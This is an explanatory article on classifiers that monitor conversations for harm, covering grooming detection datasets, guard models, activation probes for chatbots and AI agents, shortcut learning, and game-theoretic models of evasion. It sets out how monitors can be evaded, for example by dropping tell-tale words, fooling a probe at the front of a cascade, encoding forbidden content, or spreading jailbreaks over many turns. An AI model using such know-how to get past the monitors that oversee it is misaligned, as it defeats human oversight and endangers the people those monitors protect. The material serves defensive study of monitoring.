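# Shallow cues and evasion in classifiers that monitor conversations for harm

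## What conversation monitors are and what counts as a shallow cue

A conversation monitor is an automatic system that reads a conversation and scores it for harm. Online platforms run monitors on messages to find adults who approach children for sex. AI companies run them on chatbot conversations to find users seeking help with violence or computer attacks. They also monitor the work of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. Police forces use monitors too. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on online grooming, lists the FBI and Interpol among the agencies that analyse chat data with machine learning.

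Developers train most monitors on example conversations. They label each one harmful or harmless, then adjust the monitor until its scores agree with the labels. The scores can agree because the monitor detects the harm itself, or because it detects something that happened to accompany harm in the examples, such as a set of words or the length of the chat. This raises the questions of what a given monitor responds to and whether a person or an AI model could get past it by changing the surface features of a conversation but not its purpose.

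Missed harm and false alarms can both have serious consequences. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children records 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025. Online enticement means communicating online with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. In more than 800 of the reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child. Reports rose 158% on the year before, though part of the rise probably reflects a 2024 US law that requires companies to report enticement. A monitor that misses such a conversation leaves a child in contact with the offender, while a false alarm can expose private messages to a reviewer or the police. If a monitor misses harm by an AI agent, people may discover a deleted database or a leaked password only afterwards.

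### Five designs

The oldest monitors work from word lists and word counts. A blocklist monitor flags any message that contains a forbidden term. A "bag of words" classifier is a little more flexible. It counts each word in a text, ignoring word order, then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results. An and colleagues list several related methods in grooming research, including LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which counts words in categories such as family, positive emotion or sex. These methods need little computing power and are easy to inspect, and companies still use them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among the tools that scan ChatGPT for signs of violence and other misuse.

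An encoder classifier starts from a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The model converts a text into a list of numbers that depends on each word and its neighbours, so the same word can count differently in a threat and in a joke. Developers fine-tune the model on labelled examples to output the right label. BERT takes in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so developers have to split a long chat into windows (runs of consecutive messages), which the classifier scores one at a time.

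Guard models are language models trained to label chatbot prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard as classifying both the user's prompts and the assistant's responses in multi-turn conversations. Qwen3Guard, a later open-weight system, also comes in a streaming version.

An activation probe does not read the text at all. While a language model processes a conversation, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out, the probe multiplies the activations x of each token by learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

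score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

If the score passes a threshold, the system steps in. The chatbot has already computed the activations to reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini. Probes suit chatbots and agents better than messaging platforms, since two people writing to each other produce no activations unless the platform runs a model over their chat.

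The fifth design is a general language model with a written instruction to read the transcript and give a verdict. Kramár and colleagues append the conversation to a fixed prompt and parse the answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that models often refused to answer, so they supplied two continuations, one judging the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared the likelihood the model gave each. A prompted model needs no labelled conversations of its own and tends to cope better with unfamiliar material, but a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of every exchange.

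Developers therefore chain the designs. In a cascade, a probe scores every conversation, passes those with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors this way than from either part alone while sending 8% of inputs to the language model, though with wide error bars. A harmful conversation that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches the more capable language model, so evading the probe in this way is enough to evade the whole system.

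### One message or a whole conversation

A monitor can judge each message alone or the whole conversation, and the choice matters a great deal for grooming. An and colleagues describe grooming as a staged process in which an offender builds trust with a minor, manipulates the child's emotions, tests boundaries and escalates towards sexual contact. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026) reports four elements that recur across definitions: the target is a minor, the contact begins online, the aim is sexual, and the offender builds a pseudo-relationship to gain trust. Of these, only the sexual aim is likely to show in the wording of a single message, and an offender may hide it for a long time.

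Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012), in *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, measured how much of a grooming conversation looks ordinary. A psychologist on their team sorted the 47,416 lines of 75 chats into six stages of grooming proposed by the researcher Rachel O'Connell. In every chat an adult volunteer posed as the child, so the proportions may differ with real children. Relationship-forming talk, about school, hobbies and family, took up about 40% of the lines. The sexual stage took up about 24% and arrangements to meet 17%, while first introductions, checks on the risk of discovery and declarations of a special bond took up less than 8% each. The stages did not follow a fixed order, since offenders raised a meeting and then returned to other subjects, and these returns made up a fifth of all moves between stages.

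Gupta and colleagues then tested which LIWC categories distinguished each stage. The relationship-forming stage, which makes up the largest part of these conversations, had the fewest, so they expected a classifier to have trouble identifying it. The relation between messages reveals this stage. For example, asking whether anyone else is at home is unremarkable between classmates but suspicious from an adult who has already asked the child to keep the chat secret.

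Chatbot conversations pose the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that earlier signs of distress or harmful intent can change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary by itself. Those signs may be in a different conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on earlier warning signs for use in rare, high-risk cases. Some users also deliberately spread a forbidden request over many turns, a form of jailbreak (an attempt to make a chatbot break its rules). *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for these attempts that encodes each turn separately, then passes the sequence of encoded turns to a second module.

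To judge a whole conversation, a monitor needs an aggregation rule that combines many scores into one verdict. Averaging the scores can hide a short harmful stretch in a long harmless one. Taking the maximum avoids this, but then a single alarming word can decide the verdict. McKenzie and colleagues noticed that probes using a maximum did comparatively well on medical text, and suspected that specific words determined the label there. The choice of rule can therefore make a monitor depend more on vocabulary, whatever classifier it uses. A single label on a very long chat also doesn't show which messages led to it, so *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) splits conversations into chunks and labels each chunk, for both training and testing.

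### Shallow cues and behavioural evidence

A shallow cue is a surface feature (a word, phrase, style, length or format) that correlates with harm in the training data but can change while the harm stays the same. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations for their training set, the first results relied too heavily on specific words. A classifier could have sorted many of them by those words rather than by what was at stake. The team changed how they generated examples, then used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove texts in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. Length can also be a shallow cue. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* did not use one collection of conversations as a main test because length was confounded with the comparison, so a detector might have done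 well just by responding to how long a conversation was.

Behavioural evidence shows what a participant is doing over several turns, such as isolating the other person or escalating requests. It too reaches the monitor as words, so it can't be sharply separated from evidence based on wording. Gupta and colleagues found that words about time and movement strongly marked the passages in which offenders arranged to meet. This is to be expected, since it is hard to arrange a meeting without mentioning when and where. But people planning a trip to the cinema use the same vocabulary, and an offender can choose different words for the same plan. A monitor that tracked the behaviour itself would detect that an adult is steering a child towards a private meeting, however the adult phrases it.

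A cue can therefore be informative and still be a weak basis for a verdict. Sexual vocabulary distinguishes the sexual stage of grooming from the other stages, but it is also common in conversations between consenting adults and between teenagers of the same age. Gupta and colleagues warned that counting words may not be enough to tell these conversations from grooming.

### Three claims that need different evidence

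Critics who call a monitor shallow may mean any of three things: that it uses a particular cue, that changing the cue flips its verdict while the harm remains, or that real adversaries make that change. An earlier claim can be true without the later ones. A monitor may give weight to a word and still flag the conversation without it, because other evidence keeps the score above the threshold. Researchers may also be able to exploit a weakness in the laboratory that no offender has discovered.

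To show that a monitor uses a cue, researchers can start by auditing the training data, but this shows only that the cue was there to learn. A poor result on a transfer test, which uses conversations from a different source, is consistent with reliance on the cue but doesn't prove it, because topic, period and labelling may also have changed. False alarms on harmless conversations that contain the cue are stronger evidence. The best evidence comes from controlled edits, in which researchers change one feature, hold the rest fixed and check whether the monitor's score changes.

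Controlled edits can also show that changing a cue flips the verdict, but only if someone checks that the edited conversation is still harmful. If the edit removed the harm, the new verdict is correct. In deliberate evasion tests, people or programs search for changes that evade the monitor. These tests show what is possible for someone with the testers' skill, time and access to the monitor.

Neither kind of study can show what real adversaries do. That requires case files, platform records or incident reports, which are skewed because offenders who were never caught have no case files. Motive is also hard to establish. Some offenders in the decoy chats told the supposed child to delete the chat logs, or asked outright whether they were talking to a police officer. This is good evidence that they were wary of human readers, but it reveals little about whether anyone was trying to get past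 a classifier.

### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

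Precision depends on how rare the harm is, and for most monitors the harm is very rare. Take 1,000,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor misses only five harmful conversations, but it raises 9,999 false flags and only 95 true ones, so its precision is about 0.9% and its F1 about 0.02. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the same monitor would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. In the larger population, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of its flags to be right at the same recall.

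Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. The strongest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false positive rate. That is a good result on the benchmark, but the F1 would be lower on traffic where attacks are scarcer. McKenzie and colleagues tested on sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that probes could work as a first filter, where a false alarm only adds some computing.

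How many false flags a service can tolerate therefore depends on what it does with flagged conversations. A service that blocked every flagged conversation in the table would cut off about a hundred harmless ones for each harmful one. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company made more than 200 such referrals that quarter but gave no baseline, and precision and recall can't be calculated from a count alone.

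The same arithmetic applies to a single cue as to a whole monitor. Suppose a phrase appears in 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. It is then 95 times as common in harmful conversations, and a surface feature is unlikely to be much more informative than that. In the population above, finding the phrase raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 106, which justifies reading the rest of the conversation but not reporting somebody to the police.

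## Why classifiers learn shallow cues and when an evader gains from them

Training adjusts a monitor's scores to match the labels, so the monitor can learn to use any feature that predicts the labels in the training data, even one unrelated to harm. If the harmful examples happen to contain more slang, the monitor can reduce its error by giving higher scores to conversations that contain slang. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls the result a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

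Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position. Shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data shows which of these rules the developers want, and a test set from the same source can't separate them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped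 it predict pneumonia because each hospital had a different pneumonia rate. Similarly, a monitor trained on grooming chats from one website and harmless chats from another could learn to recognise the websites. Collecting more data from the same places rarely helps, because the new data has the same bias.

### Why the cue can win over better evidence

In most conversations the behavioural evidence is incomplete, so a shallow cue adds real information, and the most accurate classifier for the training data will use both the cue and the behaviour. But classifiers also rely on cues that add no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, generated 1,000 examples, each with a label of +1 or −1. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in about 90% of examples and was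 ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. A linear classifier could have classified every example correctly using only the reliable input. After standard training, it classified all the training examples correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on a test set in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Training favours the shortcut because it needs smaller weights. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, standard training moves towards the smallest weights that put every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary, though some examples may end up much further away than others. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable input. The classifier therefore relies on the shortcut and fits the 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong by memorising their noise,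 which doesn't help on new data. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there is enough noise to memorise. They also changed the training objective to favour equal distances from the boundary, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

By analogy, an explicit word is a large signal that a classifier can pick up from one place in the text, while an adult's gradual isolation of a child over fifty messages is a faint one. The proof covers only linear classifiers, though, and theorists disagree about the cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that shortcuts can dominate even when training controls those distances. On its account, shortcuts are more available to the network than the proper features, though they predict the label less well. *Deciphering Shortcut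 Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) puts more weight on randomness in training. In its model, computing each update from all the examples favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours the correct features. Developers usually train with small batches already and still get classifiers with shortcuts, so this can be at most part of the answer. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) pointed out that the earlier explanations came from networks with one or two layers, and that nobody had a solid theory for large language models. The newer accounts still depend on strong simplifications.

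Classifiers also don't always use the cues in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. To find which cues the classifiers used, they had a language model edit out each cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six, and on a different task, judging whether a review is positive, they found no cue in use. Theory therefore gives good reason to suspect that a monitor uses shallow cues, but confirming this requires testing that particular monitor.

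### A worked example in odds

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a monitor that relies on a word when the word disappears. Suppose the prior odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 1,000, and the monitor flags a conversation when the odds reach 1 to 10, or 0.1. A certain word appears in 80% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones, so finding it multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40. A certain behaviour, such as pressing the other person to keep the chat secret, appears in 60% of harmful conversations and 3% of harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 20. If the features are independent, the monitor can multiply:

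posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × …

A feature's absence has a ratio too. The word is missing from 20% of harmful conversations and 98% of harmless ones, so its absence multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 0.20 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.204.

| What the conversation contains | Calculation | Odds | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word and one behaviour | 0.001 × 40 × 20 | 0.8 | Yes |
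| One behaviour, no word | 0.001 × 20 × 0.204 | 0.004 | No |
| Two behaviours, monitor ignores the word | 0.001 × 20 × 20 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Two behaviours, no word, monitor counts its absence | 0.001 × 20 × 20 × 0.204 | 0.08 | No |

If an offender drops the word and changes nothing else, the odds fall from 0.8 to 0.004. The behaviour is still there, but the monitor has lost its strongest evidence of harm and counts the missing word as evidence of innocence. A second behaviour with the same ratio makes up for the loss only if the monitor ignores the word. If the monitor still counts the word's absence, the two behaviours together leave the odds just below the threshold.

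The word still helps catch offenders who don't adapt. A monitor that uses the word and both behaviours flags any conversation with the word and at least one behaviour, and catches 67% of the harmful ones. A monitor that uses only the behaviours flags conversations with both, and catches 36%. Each flags roughly one harmless conversation in a thousand. If every offender drops the word, the first monitor catches none of them and the second still catches 36%. In this example, the second does better once more than about 46% of offenders avoid the word.

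Retraining can repair some of the damage. The 20% figure for harmful conversations without the word came from offenders who weren't avoiding it. If all offenders avoid it, the word is missing from 100% of harmful conversations and 98% of harmless ones. Its absence then has a ratio of about 1, and two behaviours are enough for a flag again. But developers can only learn the new figure from harmful conversations they have found some other way.

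All of this assumes that the two behaviours are independent within each group, so harmful conversations with one behaviour are no more likely than other harmful conversations to have the second, and the same holds for harmless ones. But real behaviours tend to occur together. Suppose 30% of the harmless conversations with one behaviour also have the second, instead of 3%, while the figure for harmful conversations stays at 60%. The second behaviour then has a ratio of only 2, and the true odds are 0.04. A monitor that still used a ratio of 20 for both would get odds of 0.4 and wrongly flag the conversation. If the two behaviours always occur together, the second adds no information and the odds stay at 0.02. Correlation can also help the monitor, when behaviours occur together in harmful conversations but not in harmless ones. An encoder classifier can learn some of these patterns, but it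 can also learn that conversations without the usual words are mostly harmless.

The ratios in the example are generous. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's guard models, on a curated set of violations. The model flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases, so a flag had a ratio of about 9. On attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, it caught 54% at a false positive rate of 10%, a ratio of about 5. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, neither flag would bring the odds close to 1 to 10.

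### What it costs to change a feature

The offender in the example could also have evaded the monitor by keeping the word and dropping the behaviour, which gives odds of about 0.016, well under the threshold. But an offender who stops asking for secrecy runs a greater risk that a parent finds out, whereas a different word may serve the offender just as well.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Their filter uses the same multiplication of ratios, written as a sum of logarithms. For a message x with features x₁ to xₙ, the log odds are

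L(x) = log(prior odds) + Σ log[P(xᵢ | harmful) ÷ P(xᵢ | harmless)]

The filter flags the message if L(x) exceeds a threshold T, which depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. The distance to the threshold, L(x) − T, is called the gap. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the adversary Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and getting past the filter is worth ΔU. The adversary then looks for the altered message x′ that solves

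minimise W(x, x′) = Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), subject to L(x) − L(x′) ≥ L(x) − T

and sends it only if the total cost is less than ΔU. Otherwise the adversary leaves the message alone, since a spammer gains nothing from an email so altered that it no longer sells the product. In the worked example the gap is log(0.8 ÷ 0.1), about 2.1 in natural logarithms. Dropping the word lowers the log odds by 5.3 and dropping the behaviour by 3.9. Either is enough, so the adversary picks the cheaper one.

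Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each undetected spam message, minus one point for each word added. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed them and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated these changes. For each message it received, it added up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. This filter missed 93. In another test, the simulated spammer replaced words with synonyms, which is closer to rewording a conversation while keeping its purpose. The ordinary filter missed 408 of these messages, and the filter that anticipated the changes missed 164.

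These results are encouraging, but the filter had a large advantage because it was built with exact knowledge of what the spammer valued, what the spammer lost by making each change and how the spammer would choose. When both sides adapted over several rounds, the filter's performance swung between two levels. After retraining, the filter no longer treated the words the spammer had added as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer stopped using them. Later retraining then made those words count as signs of legitimate email again.

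*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the assumption that the adversary knows the filter. The adversary can only submit messages and see the verdicts, and it wants a message that passes while staying as close as possible to the one it would ideally send. This distance gives some features more weight than others, since removing the product's name from an advertisement hurts the advertiser more than removing most other words. The paper proves that, for a linear classifier with continuous features, the adversary can find a nearly optimal evasion with a manageable number of queries. The best change alters only one feature, the one whose classifier weight is largest relative to what the adversary loses by changing it. A heavy weight is therefore dangerous only on a feature that the adversary can change with little loss. The result also suggests that monitors are harder to probe when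 their verdicts are hidden. A chatbot user sees a refusal at once, whereas an offender on a messaging platform may see nothing until the platform closes the account.

Keeping the whole monitor secret is a weaker defence. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) observed in *Strategic Classification* that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. They therefore assumed that one player, Jury, publishes the classifier, and that the other, Contestant, then changes their features to gain acceptance. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the cost of the change is below 2. Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier if costs are separable, meaning that each set of features has its own value and the cost of a change is the difference between two values. The classifier ranks cases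 by the cost of reaching them and sets the threshold high enough to allow for cheating. For general costs, even a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their example of a high-cost change is again spam: a message meant to spread malware loses its purpose if the sender removes the link to the malware.

A grooming offender who wants to meet a child has to arrange a meeting, and evidence of the arrangement is hard to remove. An offender who wants sexual images needs no meeting and can avoid the subject without giving anything up. So whether a behaviour is robust evidence can depend on what the offender wants. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement, and its model lets people differ in what they want from the classifier. *Strategic Classification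 from Revealed Preferences* (2017) covers designers who don't know the costs and have to adjust as people respond. A platform gets less feedback than such a designer would like, because it seldom hears about the offenders it missed.

Making a classifier harder to game also burdens harmless users. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when an institution does this, it widens the gap between the burdens disadvantaged and advantaged groups must bear to be accepted. For a monitor, the harmless users most affected would be those whose ordinary writing resembles the harmful examples.

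### Limits on filtering text by its content

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any filter could be perfect. It applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers. The paper therefore adds a result for outputs of limited length. If a model can encode its answer, and the filter does not know which codes the recipient can read, then any innocent-looking text might encode a forbidden one. A filter that must catch every such case has to allow everything or block everything. The paper also notes that a person can assemble something harmful from harmless pieces, which a filter that judges each piece separately would miss.

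*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more exact condition for when a perfect filter exists. If a model can produce every finite string of text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. An algorithm can check an output against a list of banned phrases, but none can decide in general what a program will do when someone runs it, so every filter for a rule about program behavior makes infinitely many mistakes. A blocklist can therefore enforce its own rule perfectly, even though it is a shallow monitor, while a rule about harmful effects may have no perfect filter.

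A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, and that a perfect filter exists in principle for outputs of limited length, though it may be hard to find. The theorem is also not about persuasion. Their result on harmful instructions applies to a human reader only if that person would carry out any encoded program exactly, with no limit on time or memory, so we can learn very little about grooming from it. However, a low average error is little reassurance when adversaries choose the inputs. If a share α of uses comes from adversaries who succeed with probability σ, and each success does damage of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the error on ordinary traffic.

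Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, harmful prompts cannot be distinguished from innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof hides requests in cryptographic puzzles that take a fixed amount of work to solve, which the model has time to do and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues grant that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that odd-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. It is fair to assume that most monitors are much faster than the model, since they are useful largely because they need little computation. Activation probes are a partial exception because they use the results of the model's own computation, and the theorem concerns filters outside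 the model. The companion result on filtering outputs matters only where harm is hard to judge from the answer itself.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026), which studies leaks between customers who share an AI system, separates these limits from ordinary defects using the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a record falls in a given set. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless records, no monitor can be right more often than ½ + ½TV. A monitor that is right less often than that is failing to use some of the available signal. The behaviour in the worked example appears in 60% of harmful and 3% of harmless conversations, so its TV is 0.57, and a monitor using nothing else could be right 78.5% of the time on an even mix. That signal remains after the offender drops the word, so the monitor's failure there comes from how it weighs the evidence,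 and better training could fix it.

Despite the impossibility results, a monitor can be useful in practice if it makes evasion more effort than it is worth, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring users as well as text. For AI agents, Amer and colleagues focus on actions. A monitor that can observe and block every action can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, without predicting anything from the agent's text.

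Combining checks helps less when they miss the same conversations. If two monitors each miss 20% of the conversations that offenders have altered, and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If the same alterations get past both, they still miss 20%, and the second monitor adds only false alarms. Two classifiers trained on the same conversations are likely to share cues, so a check on an account's history or an agent's actions will usually add more than a second classifier that reads the same text.

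## What the grooming chat collections allow a detector to learn

Most published grooming detectors were trained on the same few collections of chats. Real conversations between offenders and children are hard to obtain because, as Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) explain in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, many countries forbid anyone outside a criminal investigation to obtain sexual chats that involve a child. Researchers therefore use decoy chats, in which an adult poses as the child, and take harmless conversations from elsewhere. Any difference between the two sources can then become a shallow cue.

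Most of the decoy chats come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, a US organisation. Its volunteers worked in public chat rooms and helped the police convict the adults who approached them. *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (Kinzel, 2021) describes an archive of 622 chats from operations between 2004 and 2019.

### How the source gives away the label

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, held a contest on grooming in 2012. The collection its organisers built, PAN-2012, became the standard test, and the research review by An and colleagues lists ten studies that use it. The grooming chats come from Perverted Justice. The harmless ones come from Omegle, a website that paired strangers for anonymous chats, and from public logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of group chat channels. The organisers cut each chat wherever the participants paused for more than 25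 minutes, and kept segments of up to 150 messages. Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2014), in *Combining Psycho-linguistic, Content-based and Chat-based Features to Detect Predation in Chatrooms*, counted the segments from each source:

| Source | Training | Test | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perverted Justice | 2,723 | 5,321 | 8,044 | 3.6% |
| Omegle | 14,571 | 33,998 | 48,569 | 21.9% |
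| IRC | 49,633 | 115,809 | 165,442 | 74.5% |
| All | 66,927 | 155,128 | 222,055 | 100% |

Vogt and colleagues put the share of grooming segments at 2.58%. That is about 5,700 segments, fewer than the 8,044 from Perverted Justice. The difference is probably segments in which only the decoy wrote. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012) reports that an offender took part in 2,015 conversations in the training data.

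A monitor could score well on PAN-2012 without detecting grooming. If it flagged every Perverted Justice segment in the training data, its recall would be 100% and its precision 74%, which gives an F1 of 0.85.

The source is also easy to recognise. Peersman and colleagues mention that the harmless chats include talk about gaming and programming, and that one had 30 participants, whereas a decoy chat has two. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that nobody had removed the platform-specific cues, so the competition scores may have been too high. Other pairings are worse. According to the review by An and colleagues, researchers often combine Perverted Justice chats with PAN-2013, a collection of blog posts. A classifier trained on that mixture could succeed by distinguishing chats from blog posts.

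The PAN-2012 organisers made the task harder by including chats from Omegle, where many users engage in cybersex. A monitor that flagged all sexual talk in the collection would therefore raise many false alarms.

### What the 2012 systems used

PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) set teams two tasks, which were to identify the offenders among all the users and to pick out the lines most typical of their behaviour. Sixteen teams entered the first task. The winning team scored 0.93 on F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Its system first flagged suspicious conversations, then identified the offender in each. Parapar and colleagues attribute the high score mainly to a filter that removed 90% of the conversations beforehand, including those with only one participant or with fewer than six messages per user. They doubt that the filter would suit other data.

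The same team scored 0.0002 on the second task. PAN had supplied no labelled lines for training, so every team had to guess which lines the judges would count. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the team's system could not recognise grooming. The best score was 0.48, by a team that came seventh at identifying offenders.

The third-placed system, described in *A learning-based approach for the identification of sexual predators in chat logs* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2012), shows the cues more clearly. It represented each user with eleven features that ignore word choice, such as the time of day, the number of people contacted, the length of the conversations and the share of conversations the user started. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest, these features alone reached an F1 of 0.57, word counts alone reached 0.05,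 and the two together reached 0.85.

Parapar and colleagues treated the eleven features as signs of a user's activity and intensity, but the features may also have shown whether a chat came from Perverted Justice. Of the 291 Perverted Justice users in the training data, 142 were offenders, so a classifier that flagged all 291 and no one else would have a precision of 49%. The classifier that used the eleven features also had a precision of 49%. That may be a coincidence, but even the features that look behavioural are ambiguous. *The DVL in the Details*, a dissertation on decoy and police chats, explains that decoys are not allowed to make the first contact, so the rules of the operation require the offender to start the conversation.

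Wording was still informative, despite the poor result for word counts. Adding counts of word categories such as family or anger raised their F1 to 0.78. Peersman and colleagues also relied on words. They set aside all users who had never written anything on a list of suspicious expressions, so the classifier had to distinguish offenders from other people with a similar vocabulary. It reached an F1 of 0.84 on held-out training data. When they combined it with a second classifier that judged single messages, the system sometimes flagged both people in a chat, and they suspected that the decoys had echoed the offenders' vocabulary. They used the classifier's scores to decide which of the two was the offender, which cut the false alarms from ten to three without losing any offenders. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, a short project note, supports this suspicion. It compared the chats with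 others donated by Instagram users and found that the decoys' language closely resembled the offenders' and differed greatly from that of real teenagers.

Both systems found a smaller share of offenders in the official test, although its chats came from the same sources as the training data. Recall fell from 85% to 60% for Peersman and colleagues, and from 81% to 67% for Parapar and colleagues, who suspected that some of the 254 offenders in the test were unlike the 142 in the training data. Later systems scored much higher. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) mentions one with an F1 of 0.99 on PAN-2012. Since a classifier can achieve much of such a score by recognizing a chat's source, the result is little evidence of how well the system would detect grooming on a platform where harmful and harmless chats look alike.

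### Raising an alarm while the chat is running

A platform needs to detect grooming before the offender succeeds. Researchers can't use PAN-2012 to measure how early a monitor does this, because its segments are short and in no particular order. Vogt and colleagues therefore built a new collection, PANC, from 497 complete Perverted Justice chats in the ChatCoder2 collection and harmless segments from PAN-2012. They kept only segments with 6 to 150 messages between exactly two people, so a detector could no longer infer the label from the number of participants, but it could still infer it from differences between the two sources.

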